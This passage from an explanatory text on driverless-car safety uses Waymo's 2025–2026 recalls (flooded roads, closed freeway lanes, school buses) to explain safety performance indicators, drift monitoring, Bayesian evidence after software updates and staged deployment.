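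This interim remedy made it less likely that a car would reach deep water, but it did not change what the car would do there. It also depended on predicting where floods would occur, so a car could still encounter deep water from a burst main on a dry day. Waymo was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA told the company to describe it in an amended report.

### Closed freeway lanes

The work-zone recall began with incidents involving six Waymo cars in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

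NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), amended on 2 July, describes the remedy for the 3,871 affected cars. The new software is better at recognising construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones and let remote staff give more help if a car enters one. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The return was probably gradual, since Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported it as just beginning on 29 July.

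The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered coned-off lanes. The next day, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

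California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped offering freeway driving in every city, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 19 November the company filed a second closed-lane recall, covering 4,488 cars. As of 30 November it had no final fix, and the interim remedy was to stay off freeways. California's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

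Judging whether the June software helped requires Waymo's freeway mileage as well as the counts. Cars entered closed lanes 13 times in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 times in the 40 days to 9 November. If mileage had tripled between the two periods, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 70%, but if mileage had stayed the same, the rate would have hardly changed. The entries were also clustered, with all 13 in the spring occurring on three days. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake one after another before anyone intervenes.

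### Missed conditions and wrong responses

Some of these cars failed to recognise a condition, while others recognised it but responded wrongly. The table also includes two related recalls, one about stopped school buses, which drivers must not pass while the red lights are flashing, and one about police officers directing traffic by hand.

| Event | Did the car recognise the condition? | What the remedy changed |
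|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | Yes, but it moved off before the bus had finished signalling | Software |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes, but it slowed without stopping | Operating conditions, as an interim remedy |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | No | Freeway driving restricted, then better detection of closures |
| Closed lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Unclear: Waymo gives missed recognition, wrong priorities or both as the cause | Freeway driving restricted, then recognition, priorities, speed and remote assistance |
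| Hand signals, 2026 | At first, but something then blocked its view of the officer | Software |
| Closed lanes, October to November 2026 | Apparently not always, since Waymo mentions both poor recognition and failure to avoid the lanes | Software, then no freeway driving |

Which remedy can work depends on whether perception or planning failed. More training images of ramp-closure signs might have helped in Phoenix, but more images of floods would not have stopped a car that had already detected the water. A monitor that checks only for perception errors would not have raised an alarm at the flood either, because the car perceived it correctly. To fix that failure, engineers have to change the planner, which determines how the car responds to the water. The filings do not identify which of these functions are learned, so they are evidence about the driving system and not about one neural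 network.

Correcting a system's response can also be difficult. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus and then drove on too early. Waymo said it had finished updating the affected cars in November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after that update, and that the agency was investigating whether the update had worked.

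The update may have reduced violations even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it, because the cars had nearly another year in which to meet school buses. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But police do not see every violation, so citations are a weak measure. Comparing violations per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the update would give better evidence.

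### Safety performance indicators

A *safety performance indicator* (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in a safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is probably wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. UL 4600, the safety-case standard for driverless vehicles, makes SPIs part of the evidence that developers collect while the vehicles are in service.

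Safety performance indicators (SPIs) can reveal a problem that crash statistics miss. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closed-lane entries, so the entries added nothing to its injury-crash count. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways. An SPI for the claim "the car stays out of closed lanes" would have counted every entry that Waymo noticed.

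They can also test an assumption much sooner than anyone could test the final accident rate. The pedestrian brake's safety argument depends on several such assumptions:

| Assumption | Measurement in service | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The car has one dangerous encounter per 100 hours | Dangerous encounters per hour | 1,100 in 100,000 hours, instead of about 1,000 |
| The backup radar fails in one in 1,000 of the encounters where the network fails | Share of the network's failures in which the radar also fails | Two in 100 |
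| Fog makes up 1% of encounters | Share of encounters in fog | 130 in 10,000, instead of about 100 |

Each result would be unlikely if the assumption were true. The first check takes 100,000 hours of driving, whereas demonstrating the tolerable collision rate takes 300 million hours. Even two shared failures in 100 would matter, because a radar that fails in 2% of these encounters would reduce the network's allowed failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 20,000.

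The radar check requires knowing when both sensors missed someone, which engineers can often find out afterwards. If the car detects a pedestrian at 10 metres, engineers can trace the person back through the recording and check whether the sensors should have detected them at 40 metres. This does not work for pedestrians the car never detects, so engineers also need people to label a random sample of recordings.

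### Gradual drift

Some assumptions slowly become false as lenses get scratched, new kinds of scooter appear, or a fleet serves more passengers at night. Engineers call this *drift*. It can change how often each condition occurs, how well the model performs in it, or what the correct answer is, for instance when a city introduces a new road sign.

The network described earlier fails in 20 of every 1,000 encounters in fog but only 0.2 of every 1,000 in daylight. In the dry city, where 1% of encounters were in fog, its overall failure rate was 0.58 per 1,000. If the share in fog rises by 0.1 percentage points each month and the share in daylight falls by the same amount, the overall rate passes the limit of one in 1,000 after 22 months, although the network itself has not changed.

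Comparing each month with the previous one would probably not reveal the trend. The number of encounters in fog rises by only ten a month, starting from 100, while chance alone typically makes two months differ by about 14. Comparing each month with the original 1% works much better. After three months the count is about 130, three standard deviations above the expected 100, which leaves engineers more than a year and a half to respond. Engineers should therefore keep the conditions assumed in the safety argument as a fixed reference. A running total of small excesses, like the one used to monitor predicted vehicle paths, can detect the trend even sooner.

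This check requires no labels for the network's errors, but it can't show whether the network has become worse in fog. To detect that, engineers have to keep labelling random samples from each slice. If failures are too rare to count, they can track more common errors, such as pedestrians missed in single frames. These can give early warning, but they may not change in proportion to the rare failures.

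### Evidence after a software update

After a software update, the old version's record is evidence about the new one only if there is reason to believe the update did not make the system worse. In 2020, Bev Littlewood, Kizito Salako, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao studied how to combine the old system's record with an assessor's confidence that its replacement is at least as good.

Suppose that long use has established, beyond practical doubt, that the old pedestrian network fails in at most one encounter in 10,000 ($\epsilon = 10^{-4}$). The developers retrain it, and the assessor has confidence $\varphi$ that the new version is no worse. The claim to establish, with 95% confidence, is that the new version fails in at most one encounter in 1,000 ($p = 10^{-3}$). Conservative Bayesian inference, with $\varphi$ as the prior confidence, gives the number of encounters the new version must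 complete without a failure:

$$n \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(19\,(1-\varphi)/\varphi\big)}{p-\epsilon}.$$

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | None |
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 50% | 3,270 |

An ordinary test with no prior evidence requires 3,000 encounters, and at 50% confidence in the update, the old record does not reduce that number. At 90% confidence, the requirement is 830 encounters, and a record long enough to establish a failure rate ten times lower would reduce it only to 755. Raising the confidence to 95% would remove the requirement altogether. The argument about what the update changed therefore matters more than the length of the old record.

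That argument is easier to make for correcting one rule in a planner than for retraining a network. Engineers can examine which situations the rule affects, but retraining can alter the network's output for any image, including images unrelated to the reason for retraining.

When a network is updated and old test results no longer apply, engineers can often still run the new network on recorded images from earlier encounters and count its failures directly. The images must not have been used to train or tune the new version, and the encounters must still represent current driving. The method suits perception better than planning, because if the new software would have braked earlier, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened.

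### Evidence after a move

Moving to a new city changes what the software encounters but not the software itself. The value of the record from the old city then depends heavily on how confident the assessor is that the new city is no more dangerous, as in the two-city example from Zhao and colleagues.

Failure rates for individual slices may apply to a new city better than the overall average does. If clear nights are similar in both cities, engineers can keep the failure rate measured for clear nights and recalculate the total using the new city's share of them. They need new tests for conditions that the old city lacked and for familiar conditions that look different in the new one. Waymo's incidents suggest that construction zones can differ in this way. Cars in Phoenix drove past signs at closed ramps, whereas cars in the Bay Area drove between cones beside a lane, so evidence that a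 car recognises one kind of closure is weak evidence that it will avoid the other.

### Staged deployment

An operator can limit the harm from a bad release by installing each release on a few cars first and adding more as evidence of its safety accumulates. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini analysed this approach in 2022 and called it bootstrapping confidence.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a release has no fault that could cause a serious crash. It has driven a million miles without one. If the release is faulty, let $s$ be the probability that it would have got this far without a serious crash. The probability of a serious crash in the next million miles is then

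$$\frac{0.1\,s\,(1-s)}{0.9 + 0.1\,s}.$$

This is never more than 2.6%, whatever the value of $s$, because a very dangerous release would probably have crashed already, and a release with a very rare fault will probably also complete the next million miles without a crash. The bound depends on the ratio between the stages, not their absolute length, so an operator can keep doubling the total mileage with at most a 2.6% risk in each stage. Increasing the total tenfold in one step raises the bound to 7.1%.

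Staging a release gives the operator a chance to withdraw it before the whole fleet is exposed, although it doesn't make a faulty release any safer. It also slows learning. Waymo's fleet drove about 550,000 miles a day in the second quarter of 2026, so it covers a million miles in less than two days, while one per cent of the fleet would need six months. If the company issued a new release every month, a trial of that size would never reach a million miles on one version. Operators can learn sooner from SPIs that count more common events, such as entries into closed lanes.

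### Whether fast correction makes up for incomplete knowledge

Nobody can list every hazardous condition before release, but defenders of early deployment argue that the ability to correct a whole fleet makes up for this. Each human driver has to learn about floods separately, whereas Waymo restricted 3,791 cars on the day of a single incident. It completed the hand-signal update 13 days before filing the recall. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Wilkins called the November recalls "standard steps" in refining the technology as it moves into more complex environments. Waymo can also cite its record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which suggests that deployment has prevented injuries even while the company was still finding such problems.

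A fast correction may not succeed. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes after the April measures, the June software and the November update. The people at risk also include construction workers, who get little benefit from the service. Rivers reports that the DMV gave their presence as a reason for calling Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". An average over all crashes on city streets gives almost no information about the risk to workers on a freeway.

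The absence of collisions in the 11 autumn entries is only mildly reassuring, because even if each entry had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. Learning from incidents works well when a hazard causes many harmless incidents that the operator notices before anyone is hurt, but badly when the first sign of a problem is likely to be a death.

Restricting where the cars drive is easier to justify doing quickly than changing their software, because engineers can quickly verify that the cars are staying off freeways, and the restriction works even if nobody yet understands the cause of the problem. Engineers need evidence that a software repair works before they lift the restriction. Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began installing the June software, and its filing gives no test results for the new version. Engineers would need 3,000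 independent encounters with closed lanes, with no entries, to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it encounters. They could collect many of these encounters with a safety driver on board, or on a test track with varied arrangements of signs and cones, before exposing construction workers to the driverless cars again.
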